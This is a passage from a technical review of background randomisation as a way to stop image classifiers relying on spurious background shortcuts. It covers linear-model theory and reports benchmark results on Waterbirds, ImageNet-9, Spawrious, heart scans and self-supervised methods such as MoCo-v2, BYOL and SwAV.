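Alavi also considers training data in which the core feature and all the uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label. Many weightings then classify every training image correctly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, slowly approaches the maximum-margin solution. Among weightings with the same total length, this solution makes the lowest score of any training image as high as possible.

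Suppose this classifier gave some positive weight to a randomised background. The score would rise for images whose background agrees with the label and fall by the same amount for images whose background disagrees, so the lowest score would fall. A negative weight would also reduce the lowest score, because it would lower the scores of images whose background agrees with the label. The best weight is therefore zero, which leaves the weight vector's whole length for features that always agree with the label.

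In the maximum-margin case, a feature's salience is the square of its magnitude, $a^2$ or $b_j^2$. If the core feature has magnitude 1 and an uncovered background has magnitude 1.2, their saliences are 1 and 1.44. When the two conflict, the classifier then predicts the label associated with the background, even though the core feature always indicates the correct one.

This result depends on which combinations appear in the training data, not on how often. If it held exactly for ordinary networks, the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds would be enough to remove the background's weight without any editing. But ordinary networks still make many errors on that dataset, so the maximum-margin result describes them poorly. This may be because they memorise the exceptions or because gradient descent takes so long to get near the maximum-margin solution.

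### An example with numbers

Suppose the bird's appearance points to the right label in 90% of images and the background does so in 95%. Their saliences in the logistic case are 2.20 and 2.94. The table gives the classifier's score for each kind of image, and a positive score means a correct answer.

| Bird's appearance | Background | Share of original images | Ordinary training | Half the images edited | All images edited |
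|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 85.5% | 5.14 | 3.17 | 2.20 |
| agrees | disagrees | 4.5% | −0.75 | 1.23 | 2.20 |
| disagrees | agrees | 9.5% | 0.75 | −1.23 | −2.20 |
| disagrees | disagrees | 0.5% | −5.14 | −3.17 | −2.20 |

With ordinary training, the classifier uses the background whenever the bird and background conflict. It classifies 95% of the original images correctly but misclassifies every image with a recognisable bird on a misleading background. After full randomisation, it uses the bird instead and classifies all of those images correctly.

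But accuracy on the original images falls from 95% to 90%. The classifier now misclassifies the 9.5% of images where the bird is misleading and the background would have given the right answer. Accuracy would not fall if the bird's appearance, which is the core feature, always gave the right label.

Whether randomisation is worthwhile depends on the images the model will be used on. If the background agrees with the label in a share $r$ of them, the ordinary classifier's accuracy is $r$, while the classifier trained on randomised backgrounds stays at 90%, so randomisation is better whenever $r$ is below 90%. If the background becomes uninformative, the ordinary classifier's accuracy is 50%.

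Editing only some of the images weakens the background's influence but does not remove it. In the earlier Waterbirds calculation, editing half the images left the background agreeing with the label in 72.5% of all images. This lowers the background's salience from 2.94 to 0.97, which is too low to outweigh the bird.

Much less editing would be enough. If the program edits a share $q$ of the images, the background agrees with the label at a rate of $\rho_q = 0.95 - 0.45q$. The bird predicts the label better than the background once this rate falls below 0.9, which happens when $q$ exceeds one ninth.

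In this example, once more than one ninth of the images have been edited, further editing changes the scores but none of the answers, and accuracy on the original images has already fallen as far as it will. The background's remaining salience can still matter if there is another shortcut. Suppose a watermark agrees with the label 80% of the time, which gives it a salience of 1.39. If half the images are edited, the background and watermark have a combined salience of 2.36, which exceeds the bird's 2.20, so the classifier is wrong on an image where both are misleading. If every background is randomised, only the watermark's 1.39 counts against the bird, and the classifier is right.

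The formula for $\rho_q$ is exact when the edits randomise one shortcut. When they randomise several in the same images, the formula becomes an approximation because those shortcuts are no longer independent. In Alavi's simulations with half the data edited, the decision rule gave the wrong answer in 4.0% of cases when it used this formula.

### A test on a deep network

The linear model starts with the features already separated, but a deep network has to learn them from pixels, and some are much easier to learn than others. The linear model also gives the core feature the same strength in every image, even though some birds are much harder to recognise.

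To see how much of the theory survives, Alavi trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to tell cats from dogs in tiny photographs. The training set had 4,000 images of each animal, with four artificial shortcuts:

- a white or black patch in one corner
- a slight red or blue tint
- a green or magenta border
- faint horizontal or vertical stripes

The four shortcuts were marks drawn by a program, which could therefore randomise any of them exactly, without masks or infilling. Each mark agreed with the label in 95% of images. Alavi trained five networks for each of the 16 possible choices of which shortcuts to randomise, and tested them on all 16 combinations of shortcuts agreeing and disagreeing with the label.

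Alavi measured a shortcut's salience by switching it from agreeing to disagreeing and averaging the change in the network's score. The average change was 0.10 for covered shortcuts and 5.27 for uncovered ones, so randomisation removed nearly all of a covered shortcut's influence, as the theory predicts.

Accuracy on images like those in training fell much more than in the bird example. With ordinary training, the network scored 99.2% on these images and 0% on its worst group. With all four shortcuts covered, it scored 73.0% and 70.9%. In this setup, a network can reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, so the ordinarily trained network had relied on the marks for the rest.

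Editing half the images gave intermediate accuracies of 85.7% on images like those in training and 40.3% on the worst group. The linear model would predict complete failure on that group, because four shortcuts with a salience of 0.97 each easily outweigh a core feature that is right 73% of the time. The real network showed a gradual trade-off instead of the linear model's sudden switch.

The four shortcuts were equally reliable, so the logistic formula gives them equal salience. But the ordinary network relied about twice as much on the patch and the border (7.5 and 7.4) as on the tint and the stripes (3.6 each), and in one of the five runs it hardly used the stripes. A network's reliance on a feature clearly depends on how easily it can learn the feature, as well as on how well the feature predicts the label.

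Another prediction was that once all the misleading shortcuts in a group are covered, covering one more shortcut should not affect that group. Instead, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average. Most of the drop came from covering the last remaining shortcut, because some animals were too hard for the network to recognise without it. The same kind of loss occurs in the bird example.

The additive rule is much more accurate when applied to each image separately. Alavi measured how much each shortcut alone changed each test image's score, added up the changes for each image, and used the totals to predict accuracy when several shortcuts were misleading at once. The predictions were off by 1.0 percentage point on average.

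Average saliences can hide errors on difficult images. In a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, the average saliences after ordinary training were 9.3 for the bird, 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark. The bird's salience was higher than that of both shortcuts combined, yet worst-group accuracy was only 66.5%. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 93.4% when the background was randomised in every training image, and to 93.0% when it was randomised in half of them.

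Even then, swapping a land scene for a water scene changed the network's score by 1.1 on average, but the changes no longer tended to be towards the label that usually goes with the scene.

### Learning the core feature

Making the background useless does not guarantee that a network learns to recognise the object. In the cat-and-dog experiment, Alavi also retrained only the last layer of the ordinarily trained network, using images with all four shortcuts randomised. Worst-group accuracy reached only 19.0%, compared with about 71% when the whole network was retrained. The frozen layers had learned the marks and almost nothing about the animals, so they gave the last layer little information for telling cats from dogs.

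An edit can also help while the shortcut still predicts the label. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes another cat-and-dog test, in which some training images contained a line of random pixels at one height for cats and another for dogs. Moving the line up or down by as much as two pixels improved accuracy on test images without the line, even when the two ranges of heights did not overlap. The line's position still predicted the label, so independence cannot explain the improvement. A moving line is probably harder to learn, so the network has more to gain from learning the animal's features.

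Researchers disagree about whether random backgrounds are enough or the loss should also penalise a network for reacting to them. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* argues for an explicit penalty. Its method first trains the network to produce similar internal representations for pictures of the same bird on different generated backgrounds, then trains it on the labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5% with the first stage and 89.6% without it. However, leaving out that stage also removes ten passes through the training data, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

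Alavi's results suggest a smaller benefit. The main cat-and-dog experiments penalised the network for predicting differently on the original and edited versions of an image. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with this penalty and 72.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 93.5% to 94.2%. Alavi drew a new background each time a bird appeared in training, while the other method used four fixed pictures per bird, and an explicit penalty may matter more with so few backgrounds.

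## How much background randomisation helps in labelled training

Background randomisation can raise accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds by tens of percentage points, and it helps most when every training image has a background that matches its label. When backgrounds still match the labels at test time, it tends to have little effect on accuracy or reduce it. Most of the large gains were measured on artificial test images, which may overstate the method's benefit, but a few studies have also tried it on real photographs and medical scans.

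### An early test on ImageNet-9

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues trained one network on the Original images of ImageNet-9 and another on Mixed-Rand, the version with random backgrounds. The Mixed-Rand network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than the Original network on Mixed-Rand test images and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next, where every background comes from a wrong class. On images without the object it scored about 15%, barely above the 11% expected by chance, so it had learned very little about which scenes go with which class. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that show the right object.

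The Mixed-Rand network was less accurate on unedited photographs, scoring 73.2%, while a similar network that Chang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 82.0%. Some of this loss probably comes from training only on edited images, since Nauen and colleagues got much better results on unedited photographs when they included them in training.

Part of the 17.3-point gain may also come from getting used to the rough edges of pasted objects, since the Mixed-Rand network had seen thousands of them during training and the ordinary network had seen none. Chang and colleagues left Mixed-Rand training out of their ImageNet-9 comparison for this reason, saying that it would have an "unfair advantage". They instead used backgrounds of shuffled pixels, which look nothing like the test images. The table shows their accuracies and the background gap calculated from them.

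| Training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 | 19.5 |
| With shuffled backgrounds added | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| With shuffled backgrounds and object-free images added | 81.2 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 54.2 | 13.3 |

Shuffled backgrounds improved accuracy on every version, including the unedited photographs. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on Mixed-Rand and 2.8 points on Mixed-Same, so about half of the Mixed-Rand gain is unrelated to the background's class. Chang and colleagues think the extra copies of each object helped the network learn the objects better. Adding object-free images labelled "not $y$" further reduced the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand but removed the gain on unedited photographs.

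### Waterbirds with and without the exceptions

Roder and Schweighofer published the most useful comparison with other methods alongside AutoBackSwap in 2026. They gave every method the same pretrained ResNet-50, tried a comparable number of settings for each, and averaged five training runs. They compared the methods on the full Waterbirds training set and again without the 240 images with mismatched backgrounds, which left every waterbird on water and every landbird on land.

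Two of the rival methods are standard in this field. DFR (deep feature reweighting), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on images drawn equally from all groups. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains the whole network but gives extra weight to the groups where its loss is currently highest. Both need some images that break the correlation. If the data has no images of waterbirds on land, DFR cannot include them in its balanced set and Group DRO cannot measure a loss for them.

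The table gives worst-group accuracies. The last column repeats the harder test with a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50.

| Method | ResNet-50, with exceptions | ResNet-50, without | Vision transformer, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 21.4 |
| Ordinary training with heavy general augmentation | 74.3 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 | 20.9 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 20.4 |
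| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 79.1 | 45.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 |

When the training set includes exceptions, such as a duck in a forest, DFR comes within about two points of AutoBackSwap. Removing them lowers DFR's score by 75.6 points. AutoBackSwap loses less than one point because it creates the missing combinations of subject and background itself. Its overall accuracy without the exceptions was 95.1%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training.

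The heavy augmentation in the second row serves as a control. It combined random colour changes with two common techniques, one that blends pairs of images and one that pastes a rectangle from one image into another. None of these changes separates the bird from its background, and together they lowered worst-group accuracy. So the benefit of AutoBackSwap does not come from heavy image editing in general.

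It is less clear why AutoBackSwap, which learned from 287 coarse grids, beats the method of Chang and colleagues, which had exact outlines of every bird. One likely reason is that their loss still includes the unedited images. Once the exceptions are gone, the background predicts the label perfectly in those images, so training on them still encourages the network to use the shortcut. The difference may be very large with the vision transformer because Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the settings for that network, and a loss with three terms may suffer more from poor settings than a loss with one.

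The comparison also used some information about groups. Roder and Schweighofer looked at worst-group accuracy on the validation images when they chose the settings, which someone with no counterexamples could not do. All but one of the methods stopped training according to ordinary validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

Chang and colleagues kept the 240 exceptions in their own Waterbirds experiments and reported accuracy on birds with the unusual background. This figure averages two groups, so it is higher than worst-group accuracy. Adding copies of each bird on random noise raised it from 76.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on birds with the usual background stayed at 98.4%. Adding object-free scenes as well raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds to 89.6% but lowered it on usual backgrounds to 94.8%.

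Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, provide a separate check with two vision-language encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2. On a version of Waterbirds without exceptions, a linear classifier fitted to the unmodified encoders had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5% for CLIP and 21.9% for SigLIP 2. Labelled training on birds pasted onto random scenes raised these figures to 71.4% and 76.8%, still well short of AutoBackSwap's 92%. With 5% exceptions in Waterbirds, the same procedure reached 82.7% and 88.3%, so the skewed images must still have influenced the final classifier, whereas AutoBackSwap never trains its classifier on them unedited.

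This labelled training was only a control for the paper's own method, BAP (background-invariant anchor pre-training). BAP averages an encoder's output for one bird over many random backgrounds, then trains the encoder to produce that average whichever background the bird is on. On Waterbirds without exceptions, BAP reached 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2. Labelled training and BAP used the same pasted images, so how a network trains on them can matter as much as the images themselves.

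The results look similar for images of people. Zaazou and Thomas built a gender classification task whose training images showed every woman in a kitchen and every man on a construction site. With CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 5.3% for the plain encoder, 64.6% after labelled training on random backgrounds and 74.7% with BAP.

### Dogs and vehicles

Roder and Schweighofer also tested AutoBackSwap on Spawrious, the collection of generated dog pictures, and on a new dataset, Spurious Vehicles, which has 4,096 generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. As in the many-to-many setting of Spawrious, the test set swaps backgrounds between pairs of classes. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

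| Test | Ordinary training | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious one-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 74.9 | 81.4 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
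| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5 | 87.5 | 87.2 |

On the easy one-to-one version, AutoBackSwap did not improve worst-group accuracy, although average accuracy rose from 93.3% to 95.8%. There was little to gain, apparently because ordinary training could already learn to recognise the dogs from the training images with the shared background. Group DRO, which can use such images, scored 91.9%.

The hard many-to-many version is more worrying, because AutoBackSwap still got more than a third of the worst group wrong. Poor masks are probably not the main cause. Roder and Schweighofer gave the method of Chang and colleagues precise outlines from SAM 3, and it did about as well as AutoBackSwap, whose score varied by 6.6 points between runs. The pictures can be classified, since a large CLIP model that had never trained on Spawrious scored 79.9% on the same group test. Something other than the masks must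 limit both methods here, but the published results don't identify it.

The largest improvement is on Spurious Vehicles. Ordinary training scored 9.5% on its worst group, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, so the model was relying on scenes that pointed to the wrong class. DFR and Group DRO did no better, at 9.2% and 4.8%. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% with its small trained detector, and more precise masks added only about three points, bringing it to 90.1%.

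### Large models without further training

Someone with a new classification problem could also skip training and use a large general model. Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL on the same images, and told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background. They prompted SAM 3 with each class name and chose the class whose mask covered the largest area, though the model is not meant for classification. The table compares worst-group accuracies.

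| Model | Waterbirds | One-to-one easy | One-to-one medium | One-to-one hard | Many-to-many easy | Many-to-many medium | Many-to-many hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5 | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 |
| SAM 3 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6 | 72.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 73.8 |
| AutoBackSwap | 92.2–93.0 | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

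On three of the six Spawrious versions, CLIP and Qwen3-VL both beat every network that Roder and Schweighofer trained. The researchers suggest that this is because dog pictures are common in these models' training data and nothing in that data ties a breed to a desert or a beach. For familiar objects, then, using a large model without further training may be better than training a small one on randomised backgrounds. However, the CLIP model is far larger than a ResNet-50, so it needs more compute to run.

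None of the three came close to AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds. Hosseini and colleagues listed the waterbird species in the question to reduce possible confusion over the class names. A model from the Qwen family still misclassified 4% of landbirds on land and 36% of landbirds on water as waterbirds. LLaVA, an open model, recognised 59% of the waterbirds on water but only 13% of those on land. So listing the species did not remove the effect of the background. Hosseini and colleagues warn that such models may also make mistakes because pasted pictures are unfamiliar. But the birds are pasted in all four groups, so this can't easily explain why accuracy on the same kind of bird is so much lower on one background than on the other.

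### Are the test images too convenient?

AutoBackSwap makes its training images in nearly the same way as Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds test set, by pasting subjects onto different backgrounds. A high score might therefore reflect this similarity and be weak evidence of how well the model handles unedited photographs.

Familiarity with the edges of cut-out birds can't explain why AutoBackSwap did better on Waterbirds, because the ordinary training images are pasted too, so every network in the comparison had seen such edges. But pasted images do fit the method's assumptions unusually well, because the bird and the scene really are separate layers, whereas a duck in a real photograph has a reflection, wet feathers and light from the same sky as the lake.

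Results on Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles partly answer the objection. An image generator drew each dog or vehicle together with its surroundings, so the test pictures contain no pasted objects. AutoBackSwap still raised worst-group accuracy by 38 points on the medium one-to-one version of Spawrious and by 78 points on Spurious Vehicles, even though its training images did contain pasted objects. But both datasets consist of clean generated pictures, and the vehicle prompts fixed the framing and viewing angle, so real photographs are a harder test.

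Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, trained networks to find other pictures of the same item, using labelled classes as a classifier does. During training, a saliency detector cut out the main object and a program pasted it onto one of 100 stock backgrounds. They then tested the same networks on the original photographs and on the same objects pasted onto 100 other stock backgrounds. The scores below are for one of their five loss functions, and a higher score means that more of the closest matches show the right item.

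| Test images | Originals, ordinary training | Originals, random backgrounds | New backgrounds, ordinary training | New backgrounds, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 18.1 | 18.2 | 15.4 | 18.1 |
| Birds | 20.2 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| eBay product photos | 41.5 | 32.2 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

Random backgrounds helped on the pasted test images in all three datasets. On the original photographs, they made almost no difference for cars and birds and clearly worsened product retrieval. With another loss function, the score on original product photos fell from 40.5 to 22.3.

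The product result arises because sellers usually photograph one item several times in the same room, so a network can find matching pictures by matching the carpet, including in the original test photos. Kobs and Hotho argue that the high scores of ordinary training are misleading, because a shopper's own photo would have a different background. That seems right, but it also means that the original photos can't show whether the method would help the shopper. Testing that requires real photographs in which the background has changed.

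Zaazou and Thomas ran tests of this kind on CounterAnimal, a collection of natural photographs of animals in typical and untypical surroundings. Using text descriptions and no further training, SigLIP 2 scored 36.3% on the worst group when telling bramblings from bulbuls. After BAP training on pasted birds, it scored 56.7%. In the same kind of test on cars and trucks from NICO++, a collection of real photographs of objects in varied settings, CLIP's score rose from 56.5% to 63.1%, although none of the pasted objects were trucks.

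They also trained classifiers on photographs chosen so that every car was on grass and every truck on water. BAP beat plain CLIP by 30 points in this test, so some robustness does carry over from pasted images to photographs. But BAP learns without class labels, and labelled training on the same pasted images did considerably worse than BAP on CounterAnimal. These results are therefore weaker evidence for labelled background randomisation.

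One of their side experiments may support the objection less than its scores suggest. They trained an encoder, always on random backgrounds, to give one fixed output for every waterbird and another for every landbird. It scored 90.2% on the worst group of a pasted test but as little as 11.7% on real photographs. The pasted images may not be the cause, because this training would also teach the encoder to treat different landbirds, such as bramblings and bulbuls, as identical. If the task with real photographs was to tell such species apart, the training had removed the information the encoder needed.

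Other evidence from real photographs is weaker or mixed. Chang and colleagues' random backgrounds improved results by less than one point on wildlife camera pictures from new locations. For networks that learn without labels, Ryali and colleagues found sizeable gains on real photographs, while *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) reported gains that were mostly smaller on real photographs than on pasted ones.

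A method's rank on Waterbirds is also a poor predictor of its rank on other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores for 22 methods and found that DFR was best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. Overall, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

Waterbirds may still be a good test. Bell and colleagues measured how much of each dataset's difficulty comes from a spurious correlation. They trained one network normally and another with more weight on images from small groups, then took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two gave to the correct labels in the worst group. This measure is high when correcting for the correlation helps. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Unmodified, NICO++ is hard for other reasons, so a method that fixes spurious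 correlations has little to fix there. Zaazou and Thomas had to select its training photographs to create a strong spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark that most resembles the problem at hand, which seems more sensible than averaging over all benchmarks.

### Heart scans from other hospitals

Some of the best evidence on images without pasted backgrounds comes from medicine. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound video of the heart. The scan fills a fan-shaped area, surrounded by a black background with text and measurements that depend on the scanner, software and operator. In *BackMix* (2024), Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify frames into four standard views of the heart. The surrounding text can indicate the view at one hospital but be useless at another.

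BackMix swaps everything outside the fan between training images. Infilling is easy because the hole left by the fan can be black. The training set had 14,569 frames from one medical centre in Boston. The test used unedited frames, some from the same centre and others from volunteers at 18 sites in 15 countries.

| Training | Same centre | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7 | 88.7 |
| Black background | 96.2 | 89.8 |
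| Random noise background | 95.5 | 89.3 |
| Shuffled background pixels | 96.6 | 89.9 |
| BackMix | 96.9 | 92.4 |

BackMix removed about a third of the errors at the other sites but scored 0.8 points lower at the original centre. If these figures held elsewhere, it would give more correct answers overall once about 18% of the scans came from other sites. Replacing the background with black, noise or shuffled pixels helped much less. Bransby and colleagues attribute this to such images differing from real scans, whereas swapped backgrounds look like those the network will process later.

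BackMix cut the difference in performance between the original centre and the other sites from 9.0 points to 4.5. The rest may come from differences inside the fan, such as the scanner's image quality, which swapping backgrounds can't change.

The method also needed few masks. When Bransby and colleagues edited only 5% of the training images, accuracy at the other sites was 90.8%. Giving the edited images more weight in the loss raised it to 91.4%. With only 1% of the images edited, accuracy was 90.3%.

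They also used heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the prediction. At the other sites, the share of the heat inside the fan rose from 79.5% to 85.6%. This fits the accuracy results, but heat maps would be weak evidence by themselves, because a network can have more of its heat on the object and still be less accurate. Chang and colleagues strongly penalised networks whose heat maps highlighted the background. On Mixed-Next, this concentrated the heat on the objects about as well as shuffled backgrounds did, but accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training and 53.3% for shuffled backgrounds.

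### When the method worked

Background randomisation helped most clearly when backgrounds were misleading at test time and the training set had few or no counterexamples. When backgrounds weren't misleading, it had nothing to correct and sometimes lowered accuracy, as it did on product photos and at the original heart-scan centre. When the training set had enough counterexamples, methods that take less work did about as well or better. DFR came close on the full Waterbirds set, and Group DRO did better on the easiest version of Spawrious.

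The shortcut also had to lie outside the object, in a place that a program could find. The masks did not have to be very good or numerous, since 287 coarse grids were enough for Waterbirds and a few hundred masks helped with the heart scans. The model had to be able to recognise the object without help from the background, which is easier with a pickup truck than with a distant animal at night.

The tests in Waterbirds, Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles also mostly rearrange kinds of scene that the training set already contains behind other classes, so AutoBackSwap could train on almost exactly the combinations in the test. Hospitals and camera locations missing from the training data bring backgrounds that swapping cannot produce. The gains there were 3.7 points for BackMix and less than one point for the wildlife cameras. These tasks differ in many other ways, but gains on entirely new scenes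 will probably be closer to these than to the 59 points on Waterbirds.

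## Background randomisation in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. In the most common form, a program makes two altered copies of a photograph, called views, and the network learns to give both similar representations. A representation is the list of numbers the network computes from an image. A simple classifier can later use these numbers to tell ducks from sparrows.

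The alterations determine what the network learns to ignore. If one view is tinted red and the other blue, the network has to ignore the tint to match them. The usual alterations are random crops, colour changes and blurring, none of which separates an object from its background. Two crops of a duck on a pond both contain pond, so the network can match them by the water and learn little about the duck.

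### How a shared background helps match the views

Many of these methods use a contrastive loss, which pulls matching views together and pushes other pairs apart, as *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) explains. MoCo-v2, a contrastive method from 2020, computes a representation $q$ for one view, the query, and $k^+$ for the other, the positive. It also keeps the representations of 65,536 views of other photographs, the negatives $k^-$. The loss is

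$$-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k^+/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot k^+/\tau}+\sum_{k^-}e^{q\cdot k^-/\tau}},$$

where the products measure similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the query resembles the positive more than it resembles any negative.

Suppose the similarity score of two views (the exponent in the formula) is $o$ if they show the same object, plus $b$ if they show the same background. With 100 negatives that share neither, a network that uses only the duck ($o=5$, $b=0$) has a loss of 0.52. A network that uses only the pond ($o=0$, $b=5$) has the same loss, so training does not favour the duck over the pond.

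Random cropping may already offer some protection, because two crops of an image often show different parts of the scene. When Ryali and colleagues replaced MoCo-v2's random crops with a fixed central crop, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.7% to 26.8%. Adding their strongest background edits raised it to 49.6%. They suggest that random cropping may help partly by teaching the network to ignore backgrounds.

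### Grey, random and matched backgrounds

Ryali and colleagues tested three ways of changing the backgrounds in 2021:

- **Removal:** the program replaces a view's background with a random shade of grey.
- **Random replacement:** it pastes the object onto a background from another photograph.
- **Matched negatives:** it replaces backgrounds at random and also adds a negative that has the query's background but different content where the object was.

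The program makes a matched negative by filling the object's area in the query with pixels from a random image. For example, a photo of a duck on a pond becomes a photo of the same pond with a duck-shaped patch of another image.

The table continues the example with $o=5$. It compares a network that ignores backgrounds with one that also gives them a score of 5.

| Training views | Loss when $b=0$ | Loss when $b=5$ |
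|---|---|---|
| Both views share a background | 0.52 | 0.005 |
| Each view has a different random background | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Different backgrounds, plus one matched negative | 0.52 | 0.98 |

With ordinary views, using the background lowers the loss. Random backgrounds remove this benefit, but the loss then no longer depends on $b$, so the network is not penalised for using the background. A matched negative makes the background misleading, so the loss rises with $b$.

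In practice, MoCo-v2 scales every representation to the same length, so encoding even a random background leaves less room for the object and indirectly makes the training task harder. The program also changes only some backgrounds. If it changes each view's background with a probability of 20%, both views keep their original background in 64% of pairs, and in those pairs the background still helps the network match the views.

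Training with grey backgrounds can unintentionally discourage a model from using the background. MoCo-v2 stores each positive and later reuses it as a negative, so a query with a grey background is compared with negatives that also have grey backgrounds. Accuracy was 69.3% with grey backgrounds in the queries, positives and negatives, and 67.8% with them only in the queries, almost the same as with no edits. Ryali and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the grey negatives, but the query-only condition also removed grey backgrounds from the positives.

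### Accuracy on ImageNet

They tested the variants on MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. BYOL trains the network to predict one view's representation from the other's. SwAV groups images into clusters and predicts one view's cluster from another view. Matched negatives apply only to MoCo-v2 because the other two methods do not use negatives.

The standard test is linear evaluation, which freezes the trained network and trains a linear classifier on its representations of labelled images. The table gives ImageNet accuracies. Short training was 220 passes through the data for MoCo-v2, 300 for BYOL and 100 for SwAV, and long training was 800 to 1,000 passes.

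| Method | Short, ordinary views | Short, grey | Short, random or matched | Long, ordinary views | Long, random or matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 (matched) | 67.7 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| BYOL (random) | 72.7 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| SwAV (random) | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 76.1 |

A network of the same type trained with labels scored 76.4%, so the background edits brought SwAV almost level with it. DiLo, an earlier method from 2021, also edited backgrounds but improved MoCo-v2 by only 0.2 points.

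Another experiment added the parts of the matched-negative variant one at a time, using more exact masks. The MoCo-v2 baseline scored 67.7%. Random backgrounds in the query alone gave 68.3%, and in the positive alone 68.2%. Using them in both gave 69.1%, a gain larger than the two separate gains combined, and adding the matched negative gave 69.7%.

The gains were larger when the classifier had few labelled images. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 56.0% for MoCo-v2, from 57.5% to 60.9% for BYOL and from 52.8% to 56.4% for SwAV. A classifier with few examples probably has less chance to learn which parts of a representation to ignore.

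The best probabilities for editing a background were mostly between 10% and 30%. At 50%, random backgrounds left MoCo-v2 at 66.8%, below its score without them. *Beyond Instance Consistency* (2025) similarly found that making the two views more different helped MoCo-v2 and a newer method, DINO, only up to a point.

SwAV was especially sensitive to how often backgrounds were randomised. Its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 67.2% when the probability of a random background rose from 20% to 30%. Early in training, its loss stayed at the level expected from guessing, which suggests that the matching task was too hard for a network that had learned almost nothing. Ryali and colleagues fixed this by enlarging the layers used only to compute the loss during training and by introducing the edits gradually. With the larger layers, SwAV reached 74.1% after 100 passes through the training data, compared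 with 73.2% after 1,000 passes for Barlow Twins, a rival method.

### Accuracy on misleading backgrounds

ImageNet-9 tests more directly whether these networks rely less on backgrounds. The table compares the short training runs with the labelled network.

| Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 86.2 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 7.3 |
| MoCo-v2 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 67.0 | 11.1 |
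| MoCo-v2 with matched negatives | 87.9 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 3.8 |
| BYOL | 86.2 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 6.6 |
| BYOL with random backgrounds | 90.1 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 4.6 |
| SwAV | 82.2 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 10.9 |
| SwAV with random backgrounds | 86.3 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 9.3 |

Matched negatives raised MoCo-v2's accuracy on Mixed-Next by 15.2 points and cut its background gap by about two thirds. After the edits, MoCo-v2 did better than the network trained with labels on all three versions, where it had previously done worse.

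SwAV's improvement has less to do with the background's class. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points on Mixed-Rand but also by 4.1 on Mixed-Same, so most of the gain probably reflects better recognition of objects or familiarity with pasted images. This may be because SwAV also uses six small crops of each photograph, whose backgrounds the program left unedited.

Longer training without background edits still left a gap of 10.0 points for MoCo-v2, 9.1 for BYOL and 11.4 for SwAV. The vision-language encoders that Kuhn and colleagues trained in 2026 had gaps of 11 to 12 points, although their final classifiers learned from ImageNet-9 itself.

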